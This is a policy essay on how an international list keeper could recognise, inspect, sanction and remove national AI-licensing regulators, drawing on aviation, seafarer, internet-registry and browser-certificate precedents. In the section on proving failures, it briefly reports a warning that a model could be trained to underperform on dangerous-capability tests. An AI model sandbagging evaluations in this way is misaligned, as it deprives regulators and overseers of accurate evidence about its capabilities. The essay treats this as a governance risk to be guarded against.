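On 22 May 2020 a Pakistan International Airlines (PIA) aircraft crashed in Karachi, killing 97 people. The aviation minister, Ghulam Sarwar Khan, presented an interim report on the crash to parliament on 24 June. He also said that 262 of the country's 860 pilots had suspicious licences, according to APP's *262 pilots have ‘suspicious flying licences’; to be grounded immediately*. Candidates were supposed to pass eight written papers, but some of these pilots had apparently sat none.

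DW's *How pilots acquire 'dubious' licenses in Pakistan* reports that investigators had been looking into collusion between pilots and aviation officials since late 2018. They suspected that pilots had sent other people to take their exams. The authorities therefore had reason to doubt some licences for up to eighteen months, while pilots presumably kept using them.

According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1992* (2020), Pakistan's own regulator, the Pakistan Civil Aviation Authority (PCAA), had issued the licences, and the pilots had obtained them by fraud. The licences were therefore authentic, though news reports often called them fake. If a foreign airline had asked the PCAA whether it had issued one of these licences, the truthful answer would have been yes.

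The figures spread before anyone had checked them properly. The 262 pilots made up 30 per cent of the total, but Dawn quotes the minister telling parliament that "almost 40 per cent" had fake licences. On 6 July the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) repeated the higher figure in a letter to its 32 member countries and recommended that airlines not schedule these pilots, according to Dawn's *EASA asks 32 member countries not to schedule pilots holding ‘fake’ licences* (2020).

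The list also contained mistakes. According to The Express Tribune's *Pilots challenge govt's 'flawed' list on licences*, PIA said that 36 of its 141 listed pilots had retired or left, and Air Blue said that seven of its nine no longer worked there. Some of the 262 suspects may therefore have been innocent. Grounding them before checking was unfair to those pilots, but it was probably right because passengers' lives were at stake.

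EASA quickly suspended the permits that allowed PIA and a smaller company, Vision Air, to fly to the EU, with effect from 1 July 2020. It acted because of the minister's statement, shortcomings in safety management (the system by which an airline finds and deals with risks), and the PCAA's apparent failure to supervise the airlines properly.

The European Commission could have gone further and put every Pakistani airline on the Air Safety List, but in December 2020 it decided not to. It found that the PCAA had been "cooperative and transparent", had revoked or suspended the fraudulent licences, and had issued no new licences since the end of June. The PCAA also admitted that it had only begun to supervise airlines' safety management. Its openness probably spared the country's other airlines a ban, but the national airline remained suspended.

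ICAO lifted its significant safety concern about Pakistan's licensing after an on-site audit between 29 November and 10 December 2021, but the EU kept its ban on Pakistani carriers. In ch-aviation's *EU retains ban on Pakistani carriers despite ICAO audit*, EASA's director calls ICAO's decision an important step but says the EU's own consultations are continuing. As well as the licensing fix, EASA wanted verifiable evidence that the Pakistan Civil Aviation Authority could supervise the country's airlines and had corrected its other failings.

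EU inspectors visited in November 2023 and found a critical shortage of flight operations inspectors. The PCAA recruited and trained more inspectors and secured funding for them. It also adopted a policy for retaining staff and took steps to prevent conflicts of interest between inspectors and the airlines they supervised.

In September 2024 European experts spent a day reviewing these changes with the PCAA. The next day they carried out unplanned remote checks, including on pilot licensing. They found no serious deficiencies, though the new inspectors still lacked experience and the PCAA needed to do more work on classifying the problems it found.

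EASA lifted PIA's suspension on 29 November 2024, saying it had "re-established sufficient confidence" in the PCAA, according to Aviacionaldia's *European Union lifts flight ban on Pakistan airlines* (2024). It also authorised a private airline, Airblue, to fly to Europe. PIA's first flight to Europe after the suspension went from Islamabad to Paris, ABC News' *State-run Pakistan International Airlines resumes direct flights to Europe* reported.

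Other countries followed their own timetables. PIA still could not fly to the United States when the European suspension ended, according to *EU lifts four-year ban on Pakistan state airline* (Oman Observer, 2024). Britain imposed its own ban in 2020 and lifted it on 16 July 2025 (Connor, 2025, *UK lifts five-year ban on Pakistani airlines*). *PIA gets all clear to resume Europe flights* (Ahmed, 2024) puts the loss from the European suspension at about 450 billion rupees ($1.6 billion).

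Pakistan's own minister revealed the fraud, and the country then suffered heavily for it, so another government might decide to keep quiet. The Commission slightly reduced the incentive to hide fraud by rewarding the PCAA's cooperation, much as Mozilla had treated Comodo more gently for reporting its break-in. But if selling licences had been government policy in Pakistan, no minister would have announced it, and foreign authorities might have gone on accepting the licences for years.

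### Seafarers' certificates

Shipping has the same problem with its crews. A ship registered in Malta might employ an officer from the Philippines, whose certificate states that the Philippine authorities have confirmed the officer's training and competence. A 1978 convention known as STCW sets the minimum standards.

The officer also needs an endorsement from Malta, which normally grants one only if the European Commission has recognised the Philippine system. The European Maritime Safety Agency inspects the foreign authority and its training colleges, and the Commission and the member states then decide together whether to recognise the system. All EU countries use that decision, so in effect they share a list of trusted issuers.

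If the Commission withdraws recognition from a country, endorsements that member states have already granted stay valid. Officers can keep their current posts, but they can't use a new certificate from that country to qualify for a higher post unless the promotion depends only on more time at sea. An AI licence could have a similar rule that lets a developer continue a training run but not enlarge it.

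Georgia lost its recognition in November 2010 because of failings in how it trained and certified seafarers. The Commission restored it in December 2013. Georgian officers who already had European endorsements could keep working in the meantime, while new graduates had to look for jobs on ships under other flags.

The Philippines received much more time. European inspectors found deficiencies on their first visit in 2006 and again on later visits. In December 2021 the Commission warned that it would withdraw recognition unless the country took serious measures. On 31 March 2023 the Commission decided to keep the recognition, citing the country's efforts, and offered technical help.

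About 50,000 Filipino seafarers worked on EU-registered ships at the time, so European shipowners also had a lot to lose. Seventeen years is a long time to keep accepting certificates from a system with known faults, and a country with fewer sailors might not have been given so long. The Philippines may, however, have improved enough.

| Country | Restriction | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | No new flights to the United States | 2 years 4 months |
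| Georgia | No new EU endorsements for its seafarers | 3 years 1 month |
| Pakistan | No PIA flights to the EU | 4 years 5 months |
| Kyrgyzstan | No flights by any of its airlines to the EU | Nearly 20 years |
| Philippines | None, after a warning | – |

Most of these restrictions had no fixed end date, and even Pakistan's, which began as a six-month suspension, lasted until EASA had the evidence it wanted. Hiring and training inspectors seldom takes a regulator less than two years. Most frontier AI developers couldn't wait that long for a licence, so they would probably move abroad if their own regulator lost recognition.

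### Do the audits and lists improve safety?

Flying has become much safer since ICAO began its audits, but it is hard to say how much the audits contributed. ICAO compares the actual number of fatal accidents with the number that later traffic would have produced at the lowest accident rate of 1975 to 1999. The number of accidents fell even as traffic grew. But ICAO also credits better technology and other safety measures, and it has no similar group of countries without audits for comparison, so the results would look much the same if new aircraft had caused most of the improvement.

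ICAO's repeat audits had more mixed results. Of the 89 scores that could be compared with an earlier one, 50 rose, by an average of 20.8 points, and 39 fell, by an average of 15.3. ICAO takes the overall gain of 4.9 points as a sign that audits help. But more than four in ten scores fell, which is worrying because a list keeper might admit a regulator based on an audit and find a few years later that its best inspectors had left.

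Two-thirds of the regulators the FAA first assessed had deficiencies, but by 2022 about 90 per cent of rated countries were in Category 1. The FAA calls this "broad evidence" that its assessment programme works. But it removes inactive countries from the list, and it assesses a new country only after one of that country's airlines has applied to serve the American market. Airlines from countries with very poor regulators may never apply, so the percentage could rise without any regulator improving.

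The cases of individual countries are more persuasive. Kyrgyzstan suspended five airlines' certificates to get off the European list, and Pakistan hired the inspectors that EU experts said it lacked. Pressure from abroad evidently changed what these regulators did, but that doesn't show that it prevented a crash.

Passengers may add to the pressure. Europe Sun's *European Commission updates EU Air Safety* reports a survey in which only 8 per cent of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline. However, only 12 per cent check the list before flying. AI licensing would get less help from users, because few of them will know which regulator licensed a model's training.

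### Are weak countries punished and strong ones spared?

A common complaint about these systems is that powerful countries use them to punish weak ones. The countries whose airlines were all banned from the EU in June 2026 included Afghanistan, Eritrea, Liberia, Nepal and Sierra Leone, none of which could do much to retaliate. European airlines get gentler treatment. The Commission's December 2025 regulation has 26 paragraphs on Armenia's failings and two on EU airlines. In those two, the Commission says that member states took "certain corrective and enforcement measures", without naming an airline or a country.

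Some of this difference comes from real gaps in supervision. In western and central Africa, regulators' average ICAO score for resolving safety problems was 35.7 per cent in 2024, compared with 70.5 per cent in ICAO's European and North Atlantic region. Poor countries have less money for inspectors, so a fair list would probably still contain many of them. The EU and the FAA also offer technical help, which makes the lists look less like simple punishment.

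There would be clearer evidence of bias if a powerful country had poor supervision and nobody acted. Of these cases, the Philippines comes closest, since its power came from the number of its sailors. Politics could also affect which countries the FAA chooses to reassess, because its published risk factors include inquiries from Congress. That doesn't mean politics decides the results, but a country with political allies in Washington might avoid an assessment that another would have to undergo.

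Large countries sometimes face restrictions, as Mexico did. In April 2022 the EU also added 21 Russian airlines to its air safety list, after Russia allowed airlines to fly foreign-owned aircraft without valid certificates. But the EU had already closed its airspace to Russian airlines over the invasion of Ukraine, so the listing had almost no further effect on Russia.

In the June 2026 survey, 75 per cent of Europeans said they trusted the EU to update its list without political or economic influence. Nobody seems to have asked Armenians or Nepalis, though their confidence matters more if their regulators are to accept the EU's judgements.

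## What rules would admit and remove an issuer of AI licences?

Browser makers and aviation authorities learned much of what they know about removing issuers by doing it. The organisations that manage internet addresses went further in 2026 and drafted a single set of rules for admitting, checking and removing the regional bodies they rely on. The draft is a useful model for AI licensing because those bodies are few and hard to replace, as national AI regulators would be, but parts of it would fail if applied to AI.

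### Rules written after a crisis

Every network needs internet addresses that nobody else is using. Five regional registries record who holds which addresses, and ICANN decides which organisations to recognise as registries. ICANN's 2001 rules, known as ICP-2, set ten criteria for recognising a new registry. Domain Brief's *Erstmals soll geregelt werden, wie ein RIR seine Anerkennung verliert* points out that they contain no procedure for withdrawing recognition.

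The gap became obvious at AFRINIC, the African registry. It had assigned millions of addresses to a company called Cloud Innovation, and the two fell out over how the company used them. The company's lawsuits in Mauritius froze AFRINIC's bank accounts and blocked its elections (Tanaka 2026). From 2022 AFRINIC had no board, and a court later put a receiver in charge.

The receiver organised an election in June 2025. ICANN asked the Supreme Court of Mauritius to order a new nominations committee, but the court ruled that ICANN had no standing. Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AfriNIC's Governance Turmoil* (2025) called ICANN's intervention an over-reach. Days later several parties complained to the police about voting fraud, and the receiver annulled the election, according to ISPA's *AFRINIC update for stakeholders* (2025).

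That left ICANN able only to write letters. On 25 June, ICANN (2025) warned the receiver that it might open a formal review of AFRINIC's compliance. Three weeks later, ICANN (2025) called the receiver's answers sparse, told him to preserve every record, and asked again about the state of AFRINIC's backups. By then, Cloud Innovation had asked the court to dissolve AFRINIC.

AFRINIC finally elected a board on 12 September 2025 (AFRINIC, *Board Announcement*), but the receiver was still in place almost a year later. The board appointed a chief executive with the receiver's consent, to start in January 2027, according to *AFRINIC Appoints Mike Silber as Chief Executive Officer* (2026), a notice from the NRO, the registries' joint body. The petition to dissolve AFRINIC returns to court in February 2027, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*.

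The new rules are in the *Governance Document for the Recognition, Operation, and Derecognition of Regional Internet Registries* by ASO AC, a council that advises ICANN on addresses. The council handed over its recommended draft on 28 July 2026, and NRO's *Process for the review of ICP-2 and Timeline* scheduled approval for the last quarter of the year. ICANN would make the final decision to remove a registry, but only if at least two-thirds of the other registries (three of the four) supported it. ICANN and the other registries would first have to give the failing registry a repair plan and reasonable time to carry it out.

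Nobody could amend the rules while a removal was pending. NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 3* (2026) says this should prevent hasty changes and stop anyone from weakening the requirements at a difficult moment. States negotiating an AI licensing treaty should want the same protection, since the first removal will probably involve a country whose allies may try to weaken the rules to protect it.

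### What a regulator would have to show

Under the registry draft, an applicant must show that it can meet a list of operating requirements, and a registry that stops meeting them can lose its recognition. If AI licensing worked this way, the list keeper and the regulator would have only one set of duties to argue about, but somebody would have to write those duties. Trager and colleagues wanted states to settle the structure of a certifying organisation within six months of a summit, and treated the standards as separate work. Most of the conditions below are therefore inferences from failures in other fields.

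A regulator needs the legal power to refuse a licence and to stop a training run already under way. The list keeper can check the statute for these powers, but aviation auditors found that countries often have better laws than enforcement. The list keeper could therefore also ask for a drill, in which the regulator orders a data centre to halt a harmless test job while observers time the response. If the regulator has to apply to a court first, the drill will show how long that takes.

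An issuer also needs enough technical staff to repeat some of the developer's tests. The list keeper could check this by comparing staff numbers with workload. If a proper review takes two specialists one month, a regulator with six specialists can complete 36 reviews a year. If it issues 100 licences in that time, it can't have reviewed them all properly.

The registries' rule on independence is harder to copy. Under their draft, a registry may not depend financially on any government or private party, apart from fees collected on neutral terms. But a national AI regulator is part of a government, and in a country with one large developer, fees would make the regulator depend on that company. Money from the general budget is probably safer. Senior officials could declare any shares in AI companies, and the list keeper could check whether those officials have fraud convictions, as the registries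 would check an applicant's board.

The law should also stop ministers from deciding individual licences, or at least require them to give any instruction in writing, with a copy to the list keeper. An official who received a phone call from the minister would then have a legal reason to refuse, and some would use it, although a government determined to cheat would ignore the rule.

The regulator could keep its signing key in a hardware device that needs two officials to activate it and numbers every signature. The case records matter at least as much as the key. The regulator could enter a fingerprint of the complete case file, including the test results and the reviewers' reasons, beside each licence's fingerprint in its public register. If the file contains some random data, outsiders can learn nothing about its contents from the fingerprint. But the regulator can't add a missing test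 later without being noticed, because the file would no longer match its fingerprint. This method can't detect a test result that was already false when the regulator filed it.

B's scope on the trusted-issuer list could also include a cap of, say, 50 live licences at once, and limits on where its developers are based and how large their runs may be. If thieves stole the key, the cap would limit how many licences they could use, because cloud providers would check the register and refuse a fifty-first.

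The registry draft also covers whether existing members can legally cooperate with the applicant. Export controls might forbid American officials to discuss a model's test results with B's regulator, however competent it was. Under the draft, ICANN may exclude a registry's vote against an applicant that would take territory or revenue from it, provided that ICANN has first heard the registry's side. A country that feared losing developers to B would have a similar conflict of interest.

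### Proving what went wrong

Suppose B's regulator has 40 live licences, 5 of them improper, and keeps its files secret. Inspectors could read some of the files in a secure room in B and take away only a record of whether each rule was followed. The inspectors, not B, would have to choose the files. If they read 10 at random, their chance of missing all five improper licences is (30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36), or about 22 per cent. If they read 20, it falls to about 2 per cent. Inspectors from countries without a frontier developer would have less use for what they saw, but those countries also have fewer people who could understand it.

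Technology might let the inspectors do their job while seeing less. Petrie and colleagues suggest that AI chips with a built-in guarantee processor could certify a model's test score without revealing the model or its answers. They warn that a developer could train a model to do badly on a test for dangerous capabilities, and that preventing this is a very difficult open problem. Even a reliable certificate would show only that the test took place, so somebody would still have to judge whether B's regulator drew a reasonable conclusion from it.

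When a file fails, the list keeper has to work out why. A licence that appears at a cloud provider but not in B's register suggests that someone stole B's key. However, a government could sign a licence on purpose and then blame thieves, so inspectors should compare the signing device's counter with the register. If the counter shows one more signature than the register, somebody used the device itself rather than a copy of the key. That person could still have been an intruder who controlled the device remotely, as happened at DigiNotar.

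An error looks isolated when one file lacks a required test, the others in the sample are complete, and the regulator cancels the licence when it finds out. The same gap in several files suggests negligence, especially if the regulator had promised to fix it. Missed deadlines and an impossible workload are further evidence of negligence, and outsiders can see both without reading the files.

A bribed official has every reason to complete the paperwork, so the file may show no sign of corruption. Inspectors could look for an official who keeps overruling the technical reviewers in favour of one company, but to prove a bribe they would need bank records, which usually only B's own police can obtain. In Pakistan, too, domestic investigators uncovered the pilots' fraud. The list keeper can realistically expect to prove that a decision contradicted the evidence, and should be able to act on that.

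A deliberate breach is easiest to prove with a written order or a witness. Without either, the list keeper can show B the evidence that a licence is improper and ask B to cancel it. A government that made a mistake loses little by agreeing, but one that wanted the training run has to refuse or give up the run. B might refuse because it sincerely disagrees about the science, but the test doesn't require anyone to see a secret document.

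Motive is so hard to prove that removal shouldn't depend on it. The rules could require only proof that B's regulator issued an improper licence and that B didn't correct it within a fixed time. Refusing an inspection or failing to produce a file would itself be a breach. ICANN similarly warned AFRINIC that it would treat a failure to preserve records as a sign of non-cooperation. B's motive would still affect what it had to do to regain trust.

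### From an enquiry to full distrust

The mildest measure is an enquiry. The list keeper sends written questions to B's regulator, which has perhaps ten working days to answer and must not destroy any records in that time. The trusted-issuer list stays the same, so nothing changes for cloud providers.

Next, the list keeper could add a condition to B's entry requiring a second signature. Providers would then refuse new licences from B unless another regulator had also examined and signed them. The list keeper should choose the second regulator, because B would look for a lenient one. Petrie and colleagues mention a similar technical idea, in which chips would need several states' approval for a large new training run. The drawback is that B has to show its files to a foreign regulator. B can refuse, but its new licences would then stop working.

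Narrowing a regulator's scope makes sense when it fails at only one kind of work. It might still license releases but not training runs, or small runs but not large ones. Chrome did something similar when it limited the French agency's certificates to French web addresses. A cut-off date is stricter, because providers refuse every licence the regulator issues after that date. The dates in the register guard against backdating. Under full distrust, providers also refuse the licences the regulator has already issued.

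The list keeper shouldn't have to take these steps in order. The registry draft contains a presumption in favour of helping a failing registry, and ICANN can't remove one, even for a deliberate breach, until the registry has had a chance to recover. That makes sense for internet addresses, because African network operators need a working registry every day and have no other. But a frontier training run can finish within a six-month repair period, so the same approach in AI licensing would let a government break the rules once without penalty.

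No AI proposal matches particular breaches to particular measures. The browser and aviation cases suggest something like this:

| What the list keeper can prove | First measure | What B must do to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has stolen B's key | Refuse the stolen key but keep B on the list | Install new keys, and confirm or disown each recent licence |
| One improper licence, which B cancelled promptly | Enquiry | Explain the cause |
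| The same failure again after a warning | Second signature, or narrower scope if only one kind of licence is affected | Pass a random check of new files |
| Decisions that contradict the test results | Second signature on every licence | Take the officials off licensing and re-examine what they signed |
| B refuses to cancel a licence that is proved improper | Cancellation of that licence and a cut-off date, then full distrust if B persists | Cancel the licence, admit inspectors and protect the regulator from ministers |

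The first row is lenient so that B has a reason to report a theft promptly, as Comodo reported its break-in.

### Complaints, emergencies and hearings

Under the registry draft, ICANN can start a compliance review of a registry itself, and a majority of the other registries or a petition by the registry's own members can request one. Members need signatures from 15 per cent of the membership or 1,000 members to request a review, and from 25 per cent or 2,000 to propose removal, whichever is fewer in each case. AFRINIC has a little over 2,000 members, so roughly 300 could request a review and 500 could propose removal. NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 2 Status Report Q2 2026* (2026) calls the threshold for removal deliberately high, but adds that a petition that falls short could still give ICANN or the other registries a credible reason to act.

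The drafters also feared that endless reviews would paralyse a registry, which is understandable after what Cloud Innovation's lawsuits did to AFRINIC. So nobody may start more than two reviews of a registry between its regular audits, which come at least every five years. If a registry has fixed a problem, nobody can have the same problem reviewed again for a year.

An AI regulator has no members to sign a petition, so participating states, cloud providers and developers could complain instead, provided they named the rule they thought it had broken and gave some evidence. Rival developers would have an obvious motive to abuse this process, so a limit on repeat complaints would be useful here too.

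The regulator's own staff are likely to be the best source of information, but one of the draft registry rules would be dangerous for them. It requires at least one of the complaining members to have tried the registry's internal procedures first. An official who reported a minister's secret order through the ministry would be warning the minister. Staff should be able to report directly to the list keeper, in confidence.

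Some complaints are too urgent for a review. Under the draft, if a registry can't adequately provide its services, ICANN and two-thirds of the other registries can bring in a temporary operator for 90 days. The drafters dropped the previous version's requirement of unanimity so that registries could respond faster. They kept the 90-day limit so that a temporary arrangement wouldn't become the normal one, but they didn't limit renewals. AFRINIC's long receivership suggests that a temporary arrangement could last well beyond 90 days.

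This emergency power would miss the worst case in AI licensing, a regulator that quickly and reliably signs dangerous licences, because that regulator could count as providing its service well. The trigger should instead be credible evidence that a current run is dangerous and that its licence is improper. Getting votes from two-thirds of the member governments could take weeks, so a small duty panel might have the power to suspend B's new licences and pause named runs for 14 days. The suspension would then lapse unless the full membership confirmed it, for at most 90 days.

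The panel could suspend B on weaker evidence than a removal would require, because a pause is mostly reversible, unlike the spread of a dangerous model. Developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from the last one, although idle chips are expensive. B could withhold its files until the suspension automatically expires, so any time B spends withholding evidence should not count towards the expiry.

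Before the members vote on anything longer, B should know which rule it has allegedly broken and have time to reply. Under the registry draft, the accused registry can respond in writing before the others consider the case. Each of the others then writes its own assessment and declares any interest in the outcome, and ICANN publishes the papers with confidential parts removed. Published reasons would be valuable in AI licensing because countries will suspect one another of removing a competitor.

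A foreign intelligence service may know that B skipped the tests but be unwilling to reveal how it knows, and B can't answer evidence it hasn't seen. One compromise would allow secret evidence to justify a 14-day pause, but not to be the only basis for full distrust. Trager and colleagues would put technical experts and civil society on the board of their proposed organisation, alongside states with and without frontier AI. A hearing panel with that mix would be harder to use for political ends than one made up of B's rivals.

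### Forty licences, three of them proved improper

Inspectors have proved that 3 of B's 40 live licences are improper, and the list keeper has cancelled those. Another 2 are improper, but nobody knows which. The other 35 belong to honest developers who would have got a licence from a careful regulator. The list keeper could cancel all 37 remaining licences, have an outside team re-examine them while the runs continue, or set a cut-off date and let them expire.

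The effect depends on how long the licences last. If B issued them at a steady rate, 90-day licences have 45 days left on average, and 24-month licences have a year. Suppose the outside team can examine two a week without making mistakes, and starts with those that have the most time left. With 90-day licences, after *t* days the team has examined 2*t*/7 licences and another 37*t*/90 have expired. These add up to all 37 after about 53 days, when the team has examined 15 and the other 22 have expired. With 24-month licences, the same calculation gives 110 days.

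| Response | Length of licences | Honest holders stopped on day one | Honest holders whose original licence has ended by day 90 | How long a hidden improper licence stays usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel all | Either | 35 | 35 | No time |
| Re-examine all | 90 days | 0 | 35 | 27 days on average, 53 at most |
| Re-examine all | 24 months | 0 | About 4 | 55 days on average, 110 at most |
| Cut-off date | 90 days | 0 | 35 | 45 days on average, 90 at most |
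| Cut-off date | 24 months | 0 | About 4 | 12 months on average, 24 at most |

Cancelling every licence stops 35 honest developers to catch two improper licences. With 24-month licences, a cut-off date alone is much too weak, because a developer with a hidden improper licence would probably have time to finish its run. Re-examination is worth the trouble in that case, because it reduces the average exposure from a year to 55 days. With 90-day licences, it shortens the average exposure by only about 18 days compared with a cut-off date.

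Short licences, which look safer, need a stand-in regulator that can renew the sound ones after a cut-off date. B's regulator can't renew anything after that date, so without a stand-in every honest holder of a 90-day licence would lose permission within three months, and a developer halfway through a six-month run would have to stop. At the same rate of two reviews a week, 37 renewals would take about four months, so the stand-in would have to be larger than the inspection team to finish before the licences expired.

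The registries have planned for a stand-in. Each must regularly share its records with a possible temporary operator, and a registry that loses recognition must help with the handover. ALAC, the committee that represents ordinary users at ICANN, objected in its comment *At-Large Workspace* that the second draft did not guarantee the affected region any representation in that handover. The third draft still lets ICANN and the registries name the successor, and makes consultation optional. B's government would object more strongly to a foreign regulator reading its developers' files. Each developer could be allowed to choose between showing its file to the stand-in and letting its licence run out.

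The right response also depends on how the inspectors found the three bad licences. If they read all 40 files, there are no others. If they found three in a random sample of ten, the same rate among the other 30 would mean about nine more. Only about 28 of the 40 holders would then be honest, which would make cancelling all 40 licences easier to defend. If an informant pointed them to those three files, the inspectors can infer little about the rest.

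The list keeper could usually do better by combining the measures. It could set a cut-off date for new licences, pause the five largest runs and re-examine those first. Re-examining them would take two and a half weeks, and the smaller runs could continue until the team reached them. This would delay a few honest developers, but probably none would lose a model.

### Appeal and return

The registry draft has no appeal body and leaves appeals to the procedures of whichever organisation made the decision. But it requires each registry to give its members an independent, court-supervised way to enforce their rights.

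Ordinary courts would be risky for an AI list keeper. A developer that lost its licence could sue in the country where the list keeper has its office and get the list keeper's bank accounts frozen, as Cloud Innovation did to AFRINIC. If the freeze kept the list keeper from publishing a new edition in time, new training runs would stall everywhere. A treaty could give the list keeper immunity from national courts, as treaties do for many international organisations. The list keeper would then need to offer regulators and developers a fair alternative, such as a standing panel whose members took no part in the original decision. The panel might have 60 days to rule, with the measure staying in force in the meantime, because otherwise B could appeal just to let a training run finish.

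The draft also has no clause on how a removed registry could return. It would presumably have to apply as a newcomer and show that recognising it would materially improve the system. By then a successor might be serving its region, and the draft doesn't allow two registries to overlap. In that case, return would be close to impossible unless the successor gave up territory.

AI regulators should have an easier way back onto the list, since a country has only one government and the list keeper will want its developers under supervision again. Following aviation's example, the list keeper could ask for evidence of what the regulator has done, such as licences it has refused, as well as new laws. B could have the right to a fresh inspection every six months, so that a hostile majority couldn't ignore its application. It would then go back through the same stages in reverse, with a second signature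 on its first ten licences and a low limit on computation. Licences that B signed while it was fully distrusted would stay invalid, and their holders would have to apply again.

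## Could a powerful state be removed, and who checks the list keeper?

Removing a regulator from the trusted-issuer list hurts its country's developers only if they need something from people who use the list. Country B's developers did, because they rented computers in country A. American and Chinese developers can do most of their training at home, and under some proposals their governments could veto their own removal. A list keeper strong enough to overcome these obstacles could also remove an honest regulator to hold back a rival's AI industry. European lawmakers and browser makers have already fought over that kind of power in a dispute about website certificates.

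### If the United States broke the rules

Suppose the United States has joined a licensing agreement and set up a regulator. The White House fears that China is about to overtake the country, so it orders the regulator to license a large training run without the agreed tests. The run takes place in an American cloud company's data centre in Texas. Inspectors prove that the licence is improper, but the United States refuses to cancel it.

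If the list keeper then removes the American regulator, the run will probably continue. The relying party is the American cloud provider, which has to obey American law, so the US government can tell it to ignore the list. The chips won't stop the run either, unless their makers have built them to check the list.

The list keeper may never get to decide whether to remove a powerful state. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China must both agree before the council can confirm a violation. The United States has used a veto to protect itself before. In 1986, after the International Court of Justice ruled against it over its actions in Nicaragua, the United States vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

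If it had no veto, the United States could leave the agreement. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice, but a government that had ignored the list could ignore the notice period too. The other members would then lose their inspectors' access to American data centres. An agreement between only the United States and China would end. A larger one might survive, but its members' own developers would ask why they should accept limits that didn't bind the leading AI power.

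China could do much the same, because it has its own cloud companies and AI chipmakers, though they make fewer and less powerful chips than Nvidia. If either country broke the rules, the other would probably license an untested run of its own. Fear of that response may be the best reason either has to comply, but the response itself would be a poor punishment because it would leave the world with two untested runs instead of one.

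Negotiators may therefore have to choose between a strict agreement without the two leading powers and a lenient one with them. Stanciuc reported in September that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. The G20 works by consensus, so any text it adopts will need the consent of both the United States and China.

### What other countries could withhold

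The usual reply is that even a great power needs things from abroad, starting with chips. MIRI points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them, on machines that only ASML supplies. Nvidia is American, TSMC is Taiwanese and ASML is Dutch, so a chip embargo against the United States would depend on Taiwan and the Netherlands. Neither is likely to take part, because Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence and ASML makes a vital part of its most advanced machines in San Diego.

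China is more exposed, but other countries have already used much of their leverage. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and ASML has never been allowed to sell its most advanced chipmaking machines there. Removing China's regulator from a list would add little to these controls, much as the EU's ban on Russian airlines added little once EU airspace was closed to them. Offering to relax the controls in return for compliance might achieve more. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths during a trade dispute.

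An embargo doesn't affect chips already installed. If a country's computing power normally doubles every year, six months without new chips leaves it with about 71 per cent of what it would otherwise have had. A developer could finish a three-month run on its existing machines before the shortage mattered much, so the embargo would mainly slow later runs.

Denying access to foreign data centres would put even less pressure on the United States, because the largest cloud companies are American. Other governments could ban American-licensed training runs from data centres on their territory, but the developers would move the work home. Some Chinese companies would lose more from a similar ban, because they have reportedly trained models in South-East Asia to get chips they couldn't buy at home.

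Blocking sales abroad offers the best chance of hurting American developers, which sell all over the world. If the EU, Japan and Britain refused a model trained under an improper licence, its developer would lose a lot of revenue. But businesses in those places would lose access to the model, and a government that wanted it for military use might not care about the lost sales. A sales ban would also do little against a Chinese developer that published its model for anyone to download.

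Members could make the threat more credible by refusing that one model while still accepting other American licences, since allies might be willing to impose this smaller penalty. Browser makers likewise removed Symantec in stages because it was too large to drop at once.

Under Trager and colleagues' optional rule, each member would put the trade limits into its law beforehand, so the Dutch government wouldn't need the courage to act against Washington. But somebody would still have to trigger the penalty, and a veto could prevent that.

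The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran got around the veto by reversing the vote. UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China couldn't block their return. Britain, France and Germany triggered the rule in August 2025 and the sanctions formally returned in September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI agreement could similarly let every regulator's listing lapse unless the members renewed it. But the permanent members of the Security Council accepted the rule for Iran, not for themselves. And if renewal had to be unanimous, each power could threaten to block the other's renewal.

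Another response would be to require signatures from several states before a chip will start a very large run. This would stop an improper run before it began, which none of the trade measures can do. The scheme needs the special chips that Aarne and Petrie describe, and the US government could order an American manufacturer to tamper with them. Aarne and Petrie therefore want international staff in the factories and detailed tests on perhaps one finished device in a thousand. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one tampered device if there were 1,000 of them, and a 99 per cent chance if there were 5,000. These odds apply only if the host government lets the inspectors in. The rule would also miss the huge number of ordinary chips already in data centres, which members would have to register and monitor.

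Co-signatures are the most promising option in theory, but in 2026 they are also the least available. The existing means of pressure work best against middle-sized countries, which need foreign chips and have no veto.

### The fight over Article 45

When browser makers removed DigiNotar in 2011, the Dutch government had to ask Microsoft to delay an update so that public services could keep running. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues, 2025) traces the EU's qualified website certificates partly to that experience of depending on an American company's goodwill.

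A qualified website certificate names the person or company behind a website, after an EU-supervised issuer has checked who they are. The EU created these certificates in 2014, but few websites outside finance used them. Browsers used to highlight company names from another kind of certificate, but all the major ones had stopped by 2020, after disputed studies found that users gained little from it. In June 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise qualified certificates and display the names.

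A website's certificate normally both identifies the site and helps the browser set up an encrypted connection that nobody else can read. If browsers had to accept every issuer on the national lists for both purposes, a single member state could list an issuer that signed false certificates for any website, and then read traffic from all over Europe.

The *Joint statement of scientists and NGOs on the EU’s proposed eIDAS reform* (epicenter.works, 2023), which 504 scientists and researchers from 39 countries had signed by 8 November, objected mainly that browsers could withdraw trust only "with the government's permission". It also objected to a clause that banned extra requirements for these certificates, because the ban could stop browsers from adding new safeguards. Public certificate logs, for instance, began as a browser requirement.

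Mozilla's *Industry Joint Statement on Article 45 in the EU’s eIDAS Regulation* (2023) warned that the proposal was likely to weaken internet security. Google's *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023) raised the concern that the proposal could hold back advances in web security for decades. The Internet Governance Project (2023) objected that governments would take over decisions about whom to trust, which could split a global system into regional ones.

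The European Signature Dialog, an association of European issuers, defended the proposal. ESD (2023) noted that Mozilla was the only browser maker to sign the industry statement, and that Firefox had 3 per cent of the market. This was a weak argument because Google, which makes the most popular browser, had published its own objection three days earlier.

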